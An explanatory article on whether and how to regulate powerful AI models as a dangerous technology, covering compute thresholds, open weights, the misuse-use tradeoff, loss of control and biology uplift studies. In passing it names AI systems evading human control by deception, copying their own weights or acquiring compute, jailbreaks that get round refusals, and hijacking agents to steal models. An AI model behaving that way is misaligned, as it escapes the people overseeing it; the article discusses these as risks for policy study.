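# Regulating powerful AI models as a dangerous technology

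## What does it mean to regulate an AI model as a dangerous technology?

Regulating an AI model as a dangerous technology means placing legal duties or limits on the model itself because of what it could help someone do, before anyone has done harm with it. Governments already regulate explosives this way. Most criminal law instead punishes people for harmful acts, largely regardless of the tools they used. Since 2023, researchers, companies and legislators have argued over whether the most capable AI models should be regulated like explosives or like ordinary tools. They also disagree about which rules should apply if the models are treated like explosives. The options range from requiring a report to a government office to banning the models outright.

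### Models, weights and access

The argument concerns foundation models, which learn from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models introduced the name in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) to convey that such a model is central but incomplete, a base for others to build on. The center also warned that every product built on the model inherits its defects. The most capable foundation models of their time are usually called "frontier models", though each law sets its own criteria.

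A foundation model is a large network of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. In pre-training, the developer runs huge quantities of text, images or sound through the network, often with the task of predicting the next word, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch. In post-training, the developer refines the model with smaller sets of examples and with rewards for good answers, and teaches it to refuse dangerous requests. The result is a file of weights, and anyone with the file and enough computing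 power can run the model or train it further (fine-tuning).

A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps, such as single multiplications, used to train it. Developers measure it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A common legal threshold is 10^26 FLOP. A chip performing a million billion operations per second would take more than 3,000 years to reach that total, while 50,000 such chips would take about 23 days. The largest training runs probably passed the threshold in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary on the legal blog Inside Privacy.

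The two main ways to use a finished model are hosted access and open weights, with several steps in between. Under hosted access, the weights stay on computers that the developer controls, and users send requests over the internet. The developer can then watch for abuse, limit the number of requests, cut off a user, repair a safeguard or shut the model down. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access, points out that the developer loses all of these powers over each downloaded copy.

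The benefits and risks of open weights come from the same properties. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five, taken from earlier work by Kapoor and colleagues: more people can get the model, they can customise it more deeply, they can adapt and run it on their own machines, and the developer can neither take it back nor monitor what they do. A clinic can therefore keep patient records off other companies' servers, and speakers of a minority language can adapt a model that served them badly, but a malicious user can also remove the safeguards. Websites that distribute models can delete a file, which stops many casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a determined person can still find a copy someone else has kept.

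Developers can copy some of a model's abilities even if its weights are private. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", so hosted access to the teacher can be enough. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 such examples. Distillation cannot advance the frontier by itself because it needs an existing teacher, but it spreads abilities cheaply, and a law that controls only the original model leaves its students unregulated.

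### Rules on the technology and rules on its uses

Regulating an AI model as a dangerous technology means applying rules to the model itself, however people use it, while a rule on uses covers an act regardless of the tool. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409), which President Trump signed in June 2026, does both in the United States. Section 4 deals with uses. It directs federal prosecutors to prioritize cases, under existing fraud and hacking laws, against people who use AI to break into or damage computers. Section 3 deals with the technology. Security agencies test how good models are at cyber operations, and a model above a certain level becomes a "covered frontier model" even if nobody has ever used it in an attack.

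A model that is very good at finding software flaws could help a hospital's security staff find and close holes in their own systems, but it could also help a criminal gang find the same holes and break in. A rule on use applies only to the gang, and usually after the break-in. A rule on the technology applies to the developer before either group has the model, so it may stop the gang but may also delay the hospital's access.

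Supporters of use rules want to leave developers free to experiment, while supporters of model rules say theirs put the paperwork on developers and leave users alone. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, finds that use rules can be the heavier burden. Its main example is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments wherever AI materially affected someone's access to jobs, loans and other services. The paper argues that the bill's wording might have required a small business to write an assessment if it advertised a job on social media, because the site's algorithm "decides" who sees the advertisement. This is a fair objection to broad rules for everyday use, but a much weaker one to laws on fraud and hacking, which impose no duties like these on honest users.

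A more fundamental objection to rules on how a model is used is that some dangers, such as a tendency to deceive, may arise during training. The user has little means of detecting these dangers and may be their victim.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also see problems with rules that target models. What an AI system can do depends partly on the software around the model and the computing power used for each answer. Some risks don't come from a model's properties, such as the risk that a hostile state steals a company's poorly guarded research. Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore aim the law at large developers, for example those that spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. This is still much closer to a technology rule than to a use rule, since the duties depend on what the company is building and apply before any misuse. It differs from a model rule in how it determines which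 companies are covered.

### Category, test and control

Any law that regulates a technology as dangerous, such as American explosives law, has three parts: a category of things or companies that it covers, a test for whether a particular case falls in that category, and a control that applies if it does.

Federal law defines explosives as chemical compounds, mixtures or devices whose "primary or common purpose" is to function by explosion. Few people could apply that definition to an unfamiliar chemical, so the statute also requires the Attorney General to publish a list of explosives and revise it at least once a year. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) issues the list. The list in ATF's *Commerce in Explosives; 2025 Annual List of Explosive Materials* (2025) was the same as the one for 2024, which suggests that explosives technology changes slowly.

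ATF's *Explosives Questions and Answers* explains that, with certain exemptions, anyone who wants to transport, ship or receive explosives must first get a federal licence or permit. Applicants must have suitable storage and must not fall into any category of prohibited persons. Once approved, they must record what enters and leaves each store by the end of the next business day and take an inventory at least once a year. The government does not have to show that any of them means harm. Purpose matters only in limited cases. For example, a person buying 50 pounds or less of commercially made black powder, solely for sporting, recreational or cultural use in antique firearms, does not have to fill in a form, but buying any quantity for another purpose requires a licence or permit.

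Executive Order 14409 has the same structure. Its category is models with advanced cyber capabilities. The test is a classified set of benchmarks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. The control is mild because it is voluntary. Developers can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners.

The law needs a clear test for which models it covers. According to LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a company that cannot tell whether a law covers its model may comply at needless expense or break the law unintentionally. The test is harder to write for AI than for dynamite because a foundation model, unlike dynamite, has no primary purpose, and an annual list cannot include a model that a developer is still training. Legislators have therefore looked for proxies, mainly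 training compute.

### The 2023 proposal

The idea in its present form dates from July 2023, when the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed a separate regime for "frontier AI models". It defined these as highly capable foundation models that could have dangerous capabilities, sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. Examples included enabling a non-expert to make a biological weapon, causing catastrophic harm through cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. The paper's 24 authors came from universities, research institutes, and companies that such a regime would cover, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They warned that regulation can strengthen established firms.

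The definition says "could" because the authors wanted the rules to apply before anyone knew whether the next model had such capabilities. They did not think the models of 2023 had them. They suggested using a very large amount of training compute as a first way to pick out candidates, and admitted that the definition was too imprecise to serve as law. It also deliberately excludes some dangerous systems. Researchers had once set a drug-discovery program to look for toxic molecules, and it produced over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. The definition excludes that program because it is a narrow tool. The authors reasoned that someone who builds a narrow tool to find poisons intends or at least foresees the harm, and that more targeted laws can deal with such cases.

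Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons why general-purpose models need their own regulatory regime. One is that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. Overall performance tends to improve smoothly as models grow, but particular skills sometimes jump (they acknowledge that other researchers dispute how real the jumps are), and nobody can test for every possible task. A model can also gain abilities after release, when users fine-tune it, connect it to a search engine or discover that it answers better when asked to reason step by step. A safety test on the day of release therefore does not show what the model will be able to do a year later.

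Developers also struggle to make a released model safe. Users find "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's refusals, and developers have to defend against abilities they may not know the model has. They also can't always tell from a request whether the result will be used for harm, because the same copywriting skill can be used for a company newsletter or a propaganda campaign.

The remaining reason is proliferation. Training a frontier model is expensive but running one is far cheaper, so many more people could misuse a model than could build one. In February 2023, Meta let researchers apply for access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. The next month, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 fine-tuning LLaMA on the outputs of an OpenAI model to try to recreate ChatGPT. Later work found that models trained this way fell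 short of the larger model.

The strongest part of the paper's case is that the three problems make one another worse. If a developer discovers a dangerous ability only after release, when the weights are already on thousands of computers, nobody can correct the mistake.

By late 2026, the European Union regulated general-purpose models with "systemic risk" as a separate class. LawAI explains that a model was presumed to belong to this class if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. In the United States, the White House had ordered an official test for cyber capabilities, but developers could choose whether to participate, and the order did not authorize mandatory licensing.

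### How strong a claim is "dangerous"?

People who call a model dangerous may be making claims of very different strength, and evidence that supports a weaker claim may be far from enough to support a stronger one.

The mildest form of regulation treats a model as dangerous enough to report on. The developer must tell the government what it is building, but may continue unless the government finds a reason to step in. For example, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set reporting requirements for companies developing models above 10^26 FLOP. A reasonable suspicion of danger is enough to justify such a rule, since part of its purpose is to find out whether the danger is real.

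A licensing system rests on the stronger claim that a model is dangerous until shown safe, so the developer must make its case first, as a drug company must before selling a medicine. Anderljung and colleagues discussed requiring licences for wide release and possibly for development too, since a model can be stolen before its release. They noted that experimental aircraft in the United States need special certification even for test flights. But they would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate, and they thought it might be excessive for the models of 2023. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in the world, so a regulator who demands proof of safety may have to either refuse every licence or accept tests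 that prove little.

The strongest claim is that a model is too dangerous for anyone to be licensed to build. Proponents of this claim have to argue that the risk begins with training or possession, and that no safeguard would reduce it enough. Some drafts apply the claim to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability across most tasks) or to any training run above a fixed size.

Explosives law requires daily records and permits, and it bans one kind of explosive. It is illegal to make, import or possess plastic explosive that lacks a detection agent, an additive that helps screeners find it, with a narrow exception for the military and federal law enforcement. The ban places little burden on legitimate users, because licensed buyers can get plastic explosive that contains the agent. People who want to ban a class of AI models have to identify a lawful substitute or show that the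 danger is grave enough to justify a ban without one.

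## Why would misuse justify controlling the model and not only the misuser?

The usual reason for treating an AI model as dangerous is that someone might use it to build a weapon or cripple a power grid. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) examine when this risk justifies restricting the model as well as pursuing the person who misuses it. Both worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford, and Markus Anderljung was the lead author of the *Frontier AI Regulation* white paper. They accept that society usually does better to limit the harm or punish the offender, and they argue for restricting the model only in exceptional cases.

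### From intent to harm

Anderljung and Hazell define misuse as the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes, which leaves out accidents and incompetence. They call the path from a malicious plan to its consequences the Misuse Chain and divide it into stages.

Someone who wants to poison a crowd with a new toxin first needs several capabilities: a model that can propose the molecule, chemicals, equipment and a way to spread the toxin. The misuse comes next and does harm by exposing people to the poison. The authorities then respond.

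Governments and companies can intervene at any of these points. At the capability stage, a developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, filter the model's answers, or check customers against lists of known criminals. A government can restrict the specialised chips that large models run on, or the non-AI ingredients. Export controls under the Chemical Weapons Convention mostly cover chemicals and their precursors, with less weight on information about how to make them. Once misuse is under way, defenders can limit the damage, as email providers do by screening out fraudulent messages. Afterwards, courts can punish the offender, and lawmakers can shift some of the loss onto companies that could have prevented it. American law, for instance, lets cardholders challenge unauthorised credit card charges above $50, which gives banks a reason to spend on security.

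Some measures at the capability stage make misuse easier to deal with later, even though they do not prevent it. A developer that logs which molecules its model has proposed, and to whom, can help the police find a poisoner. Such measures place very little burden on honest users, apart from some loss of privacy.

One reason to control the model itself is that its developer is well placed to do so. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) compares the companies that supply models with the businesses that deploy agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision. The suppliers arguably have far more leverage over misuse, because they decide when to release a new capability, who can have it and how to secure it.

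But a developer who acts early also knows little about what each user intends. Anderljung and Hazell call capability restrictions "often a blunt tool" for this reason. Someone who acts later can see what the user made with the model and what they did with the result.

### Why punishment may come too late

The legal economist Steven Shavell's *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003) offers a general theory of when a state should prevent an act and when it should wait and punish it. In this theory, the threat of punishment works only if the state is likely to catch the offender and can impose a penalty heavy enough to deter. If people who pollute a reservoir are hard to catch, the state does better to fence the reservoir.

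Shavell gives an example in which an act brings the offender a benefit of 50 and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm of 100 exceeds the benefit, so the state should want to deter the act. If the state fines people only when harm occurs, the fine must be at least 500, because a 10% chance of losing 500 is an expected loss of 50. That fine won't deter someone who owns less than 500. If the state fines the act itself, whether or not harm follows, it can deter anyone who owns at least 50.

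This gap becomes enormous with mass-casualty attacks. Nobody could pay compensation for thousands of deaths, and the threat of prison does little to deter an attacker who expects to die or to be protected by their government. Defence is also difficult. Anderljung and Hazell point out that a chemical attacker has a vast choice of targets, so they favour legal intervention as early as possible, for example when someone is planning an attack.

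Early intervention does not require controlling models, however. Criminal law already punishes attempts, and the police can arrest a plotter without restricting anyone's software, but finding the plotter is difficult. If the police can do that reliably, the case for controlling the model is much weaker, at least where misuse is the only worry.

Shavell also argues that if the state cannot tell which acts are dangerous, it may do better to wait to intervene until it has more evidence. His example is a state that cannot predict who will threaten others with a gun, and so may be wiser to punish people who brandish guns than to stop everyone from carrying them. Most questions to an AI model are at least as ambiguous as carrying a gun. The case for prevention therefore holds only if the harm is so severe, or offenders are so hard to deter, that the state cannot safely wait for the evidence.

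### The cost to everyone else

A restriction that stops attackers will usually stop some honest users as well. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and express it as two ratios, which they multiply together:

Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses caught) × (average effect on the misuses caught ÷ average effect on the uses caught)

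The product equals the harm prevented divided by the benefit lost. If it is above 1, the restriction does more good than harm, before counting what it costs to run. (In one sentence of the paper the Targetedness Ratio is upside down. The formula is the version that fits the argument.)

Suppose a model has 10 million users, 10 of whom intend grave harm. A broad rule, such as refusing everyone who cannot prove they work for a recognised institution, stops 9 of the 10. A more targeted rule, which looks for suspicious patterns over many requests, stops the same 9.

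| | Broad rule | Targeted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers stopped | 9 | 9 |
| Legitimate users shut out | 500,000 (5%) | 1,000 (0.01%) |
| Legitimate users shut out per attacker stopped | about 55,600 | about 111 |
| Share of attackers caught ÷ share of legitimate users caught | 18 | 9,000 |

Now suppose that losing access costs each legitimate user $200. The broad rule then costs them $100 million, so it is worth having only if each attacker it stops would otherwise have done more than about $11 million of damage on average. For the targeted rule, the figure is about $22,000. If a successful attack does $1 billion of damage, a common threshold in American definitions of catastrophic risk, the broad rule is worth having when the model adds at least 1 in 90 to each attacker's chance of success, and the targeted rule is worth having when it adds at least 1 in 45,000.

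The broad and targeted rules stop attackers equally well, so they differ only in their effect on innocent people. Very severe harm can justify even the broad rule, but justifying the targeted rule takes far less evidence that an attack would succeed. The targeted rule is still hard on innocent people, who make up more than 99% of those it shuts out.

Nobody knows most of the real inputs. A developer cannot count the would-be murderers among its users, so it cannot say what share of them a rule would catch. The chance that someone would succeed with the model and fail without it is also uncertain, and may differ between a trained biologist and a novice. The $200 is easier to estimate but leaves out losses to third parties. For example, if academics lose access to a model, the public also loses their criticism of its flaws.

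A rule this targeted may not exist. Anderljung and Hazell cite an OpenAI detector of AI-written text, released in early 2023, that recognised 26% of such text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. It was therefore about 3 times as likely to flag AI-written text as human writing, while the equivalent ratio for the invented rule is 9,000. Spotting AI-written text is a different task from spotting attackers, but anyone who proposes a highly targeted rule should have to show that it works.

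### Three conditions for a restriction

Without reliable numbers, Anderljung and Hazell name three conditions that strengthen the case for restricting a capability: measures later in the chain are not effective enough, the potential harm is high, and there is a targeted way to intervene.

Harm can be high relative to a tool's benefits or in absolute terms. DeepNude, an application that removed people's clothes from photographs, had so little legitimate value that society would lose almost nothing by suppressing it. A frontier model's legitimate uses are worth a great deal, but its worst misuses may still be grave enough to justify spending heavily on a well-targeted restriction, though their gravity alone would not justify spending as much on a blunt one.

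Toxin design comes closest to meeting all three conditions. To get thousands of toxic molecules from MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program, its makers only had to swap a 1 and a 0 in its code and run it for a few hours on a 2015 laptop. Anderljung and Hazell propose restrictions that would hardly affect most drug researchers: the owners of such programs would offer only hosted access, block any molecule above a set toxicity, and let researchers who work on antidotes apply for an exception.

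But the makers of MegaSyn used public data and software, so a competent chemist could build another one. The two authors concede this and say that controls outside AI, such as requiring chemical suppliers to screen their orders, are probably more important. So even in one of their best cases for restricting a capability, the model is not the best place to intervene.

Spear phishing, in which a fraudster writes a message tailored to one victim, is a poor candidate for restriction. The message may look like a marketing email, so a model that refuses to write one will also refuse many honest requests. Email providers can screen incoming messages whether or not an AI wrote them. Anderljung and Hazell would still like developers to log suspicious requests, but they expect better defences for recipients to be the most effective measures.

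They add that a restriction often works best if its details are secret, since drivers who know where the speed cameras are slow down only there. Secrecy is awkward for a law, because a developer needs to know what it must do and the public needs to know whether the rule is fair.

### Three objections and their replies

One common objection is that the dangerous knowledge is already in libraries and on the internet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts this, but finds that a general-purpose model helps a novice find the relevant parts faster and apply them to the task at hand. A model can also supply some of the practical know-how that people normally pick up in a laboratory. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) represents the point as a function:

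effective capability = f(the user's own capability, the AI's capability, outside access)

"Outside access" covers whatever external resources the user and model can reach. Even if a textbook contains the same facts, the model may still help an attacker, who needs more than facts. This argument depends on measurements of uplift, because restricting a model achieves nothing if it gives attackers no additional help. For biological weapons, those measurements were mixed when the safety report appeared.

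Critics also object that restrictions deprive defenders of useful tools, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that overly broad restrictions could weaken national security. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan support the objection with a historical example in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. Automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years. Anyone could download them, and they became a standard part of cyber defence.

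The usual reply is to give the model to defenders first, as Anthropic did with Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities announced in April 2026. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that organisations such as Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used a private version to find and repair flaws before anyone could exploit them, and suggests that a few weeks' head start may have been enough. This is good evidence for giving trusted organisations early access to cyber capabilities, but only if they can use the time. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay lists schools, hospitals and power grids among the systems most at risk, and many of these lack the staff to do what Mozilla did. Defending against biological misuse is harder still, because developing a vaccine or stockpiling protective equipment takes far longer than patching a browser.

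The strongest objection is that attackers will switch tools. Suppose that, in the invented example, 6 of the 9 blocked attackers turn to an open-weight model and carry on. Each rule then stops only 3 people, and the broad rule shuts out about 167,000 legitimate users for each attacker it stops.

Switching also gets easier with time. Training GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price two years later. By 2024, 29 organisations had used more computing power to train a model than GPT-3 required. Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the ability to help a novice make smallpox stays equally dangerous while the cost of reaching it falls. A state that wants to keep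 everyone from getting it must therefore watch a growing number of people, with less and less success.

Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, still sees value in delay. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and favours limited restrictions that lengthen it. Bernardi and colleagues, who include Anderljung, describe three kinds of measures society can take in that time: those that make an attack harder or riskier to attempt, those that make it less likely to succeed, and those that reduce the damage afterwards. For an attack on a power grid, these might be better intruder detection, stronger cyber defences, and spare equipment with a plan for rapid repair. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay, which opposes strict controls, also grants that restricting access might help in the short run.

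Misuse is a fairly good reason to delay the spread of a dangerous capability, but a much weaker reason to try to contain it permanently. The delay is worth its drawbacks only if governments and companies use it to improve defences, because restricting models only postpones the problem.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues against model restrictions because they burden toolmakers and the public instead of the people who do the harm. The Misuse-Use Tradeoff counts what honest users lose, but that total doesn't show whether it is fair to make them bear the loss. Explosives law puts the same kind of burden on quarry owners, and few people object. But it burdens the general public much less, because most people never need dynamite.

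### Misuse and loss of control call for different controls

Misuse is only one of the dangers that people attribute to powerful models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three classes:

- **Malicious use** covers crime with AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
- **Malfunctions** include unreliable behaviour, such as false medical advice, and loss of control.
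- **Systemic risks** come from widespread use and include lost jobs and weakened human autonomy. (European law gives the term a different meaning and applies it to models that pose risks of large-scale harm.)

Unlike malicious use, loss of control doesn't require a malicious person. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that misuse can happen while a system follows its user's instructions. In a loss-of-control scenario, one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The two dangers can overlap, since someone could deliberately build or instruct a system to escape human control.

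If the worry is misuse, the controls should keep the model away from dangerous people. Developers vet their users, keep the weights private, and test before release whether the model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Vetting is not enough, because an attacker can hijack an agent whose operator could pass any identity check. *Regulating AI Agents* describes attackers who do this to steal an AI company's models, perhaps by hijacking an agent inside the company.

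Loss of control has causes other than misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it would require a system with sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. Checking customers' identities does little to change any of these. A regulator could instead limit how capable a system developers may build, require evidence about how it behaves, or restrict what it can access. Access matters because a system connected to cloud computing could acquire more computing power or copy its own weights elsewhere, while a customer-service chatbot could not.

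These controls have to apply inside the company too. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that frontier developers often do their own research with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. Such a model may also be able to read the company's code and start training runs. Someone worried only about misuse might accept this because the users are employees, not strangers, but it would concern someone worried about loss of control, because a very capable system has few safeguards and a lot of access.

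Laws do not always match their controls to the danger they name. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025, would have the government evaluate loss-of-control scenarios. But Kwon and Casper find that it could be enforced only against systems that a company releases, so it would not reach models used only internally. California's SB 53 does cover internal use, but leaves key terms such as "extensively" undefined. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) suggests that developers may increasingly keep their best systems to themselves for competitive advantage, which would make rules based on release even less useful. Leicht and Phillips-Robins make the same criticism of American policy in 2026, arguing that checks before release can miss some of the most serious future risks.

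However, the evidence for loss of control is weaker than the evidence for misuse, since criminals and state-backed hackers already use AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on research published before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time could not yet cause a loss of control, and experts disagreed about whether any system ever would. Anyone who argues from loss of control is therefore asking for more intrusive rules because of a more speculative danger.

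This may be why some advocates prefer to talk about misuse. Toner suspects that people who mainly fear an AI takeover talk about hackers and terrorists because it sounds more respectable, and she calls misuse a "fig leaf" for their real concern. She thinks this makes them less convincing, because they appear to want permanent surveillance to stop terrorists when many of them want only a delay of a year or two.

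It also obscures which controls would work. Toner's argument about falling costs does not apply to the most capable systems at any given time, which still need enormous computing clusters that a government can find and count. Limits on the largest training runs would do little to stop terrorists in the long term, because the capabilities they want will soon need much less computing power. Such limits make more sense against loss of control, if that danger lies mainly in the most capable systems.

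## How much do current models help people who want to cause harm?

People who argue about how much AI models help attackers often confuse three things: what a model can do, how much more a particular person can do with it, and how much damage people have done with it.

### Capability, uplift and harm

| Quantity | Question | Example in biology | Example in hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | What can the model do? | It answers virology questions better than experts | It takes over a simulated company network |
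| Uplift | How much more can a person do with it than with other tools? | Novices grow cells more often with it than with a search engine | One hacker does the work of a team |
| Harm | What damage has occurred? | People fall ill | Criminals steal customers' records |

A model may have a capability without giving its users any uplift. A trained virologist learns little from a model that repeats textbook methods, and a novice may be unable to tell its good answers from its bad ones. Even when a model does give uplift, it may cause no harm, either because nobody with access wants to hurt people or because defences hold. People can also cause harm with a model that gives them no uplift. For example, a gang that has stolen data for years may start using a model and steal no more than it would have without it.

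In simplified form:

added harm = number of attempts × (chance of success with the model − chance without it) × damage from each success

The part in brackets is the uplift. The formula leaves out that a model might lead more people to attempt an attack, or make a successful attack more damaging. Even for this simplified formula, a high score on a capability test doesn't provide any of the numbers needed.

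### A laboratory trial with novices

The best public evidence on how much models help people with biology comes from a randomised trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone, with AI tools blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally catch dangerous requests, so these filters cannot explain the result.

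The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to measure small volumes of liquid, grow human cells, assemble DNA, produce a virus that is not known to cause disease, and measure RNA. The researchers gave them goals and a list of materials, some of them irrelevant, but no instructions. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

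| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | 0.025 |

The P value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the models if they made no difference. The trial found no benefit on the main outcome. But there were only nine successes in total, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut success to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for far more successes, and they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

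The other results suggest a modest benefit. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and successfully grew cells about six days sooner. The result for regular attenders is statistically significant by the usual standard, but it is one of many comparisons and excludes dropouts.

The researchers also pooled results from the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. They estimated that access to AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 (under the model, there is a 95% probability that the true value is in this range).

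How much risk a ratio like this adds depends on the chance of success without AI. Suppose a novice has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a weapon without AI. Multiplying that by 1.42 adds about 1 in 2,400, and multiplying it by 2.62 adds about 1 in 600. In the earlier invented example of the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, the broad rule was worth having only if the model added at least 1 in 90, while the targeted rule needed 1 in 45,000, so only the targeted rule would be worthwhile here. But the 1 in 1,000 is a guess, and the trial cannot establish the real figure because its participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one project.

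### What the trial implies for newer models

The models of late 2026 are much more capable than the ones in the trial, so its result applies to them only where something other than the model held participants back. The trial's models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells. They did worse at helping participants assemble DNA, which required analysing sequences, and often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A better model could fix those errors, but it would help less with unsteady hands or difficulty recognising sick cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because it let them watch someone do the work.

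Users will also change. Participants had four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40% of the group with models never uploaded a picture for the models to examine. People who use such tools every day may get more out of them. The trial's results also don't cover trained biologists, who can spot wrong answers and ask better questions. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

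So the null result is weak evidence that the newest models are safe, but much better evidence against inferring uplift directly from benchmark scores. By mid-2025, leading models beat experts on several written biology tests. A panel of specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% of the group with models would complete the core tasks, compared with 12% of the group without them. The actual figures were far lower, and the expected gap did not appear. Anyone who infers from a 2026 benchmark that novices can now build a virus may be making the same mistake. But a trial is unlikely to settle the matter in time for a model's release. Hong and colleagues published six months after their last session, and by then developers had replaced most of the models used in the trial.

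### How Anthropic classifies its newest models

Developers therefore have to judge biological risk from quicker tests. Anthropic uses two thresholds, CB-1 for help with making known chemical or biological weapons and CB-2 for help with making novel ones. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, because the model's failures limit its ability to replace scarce human experts. Anthropic sells the model with the stricter biological safeguards it had already applied to other models.

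Anthropic reached the same verdict on CB-2 in November for Claude Mythos 5.2, a version of its strongest public model that has looser safeguards and is available only to approved organisations. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main biology results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Teams of experts used the model on two research problems, one of them about viruses that infect bacteria, and graders scored their reports. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the work, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Of 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

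These numbers suggest that experts save a lot of time, a form of uplift that the trial with novices could not detect. But they rest on estimates of what would have happened without the model, because there was no comparison group. Participants' opinions are a poor substitute for one. In the Hong trial, people without access to AI became more convinced over time that it would have helped them, while those who used it became less convinced that it had.

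The Mythos 5.2 results also show that a model can work quickly without having good judgement. The model was strong at reviewing literature and analysing data but overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work. A hostile team with a good biologist could correct for that, so the low feasibility scores are more reassuring about amateurs than about a state weapons programme. In June, Anthropic (2026) had already concluded that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, even though it judged the model to be below the CB-2 threshold. It found that judgement much less clear than for earlier models.

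Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 has not crossed CB-2, but complains that nobody outside the company knows what score would have counted as crossing it. He also doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand. If each model is only slightly better than the last, the company may never see an obvious reason to change its verdict.

Anthropic has also changed its CB-2 threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a website that tracks companies' policies, the threshold used to concern help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Since a revision in 2026, a model meets it only if it could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it appears to be a higher bar, because a model can help a team a great deal without replacing its best scientist.

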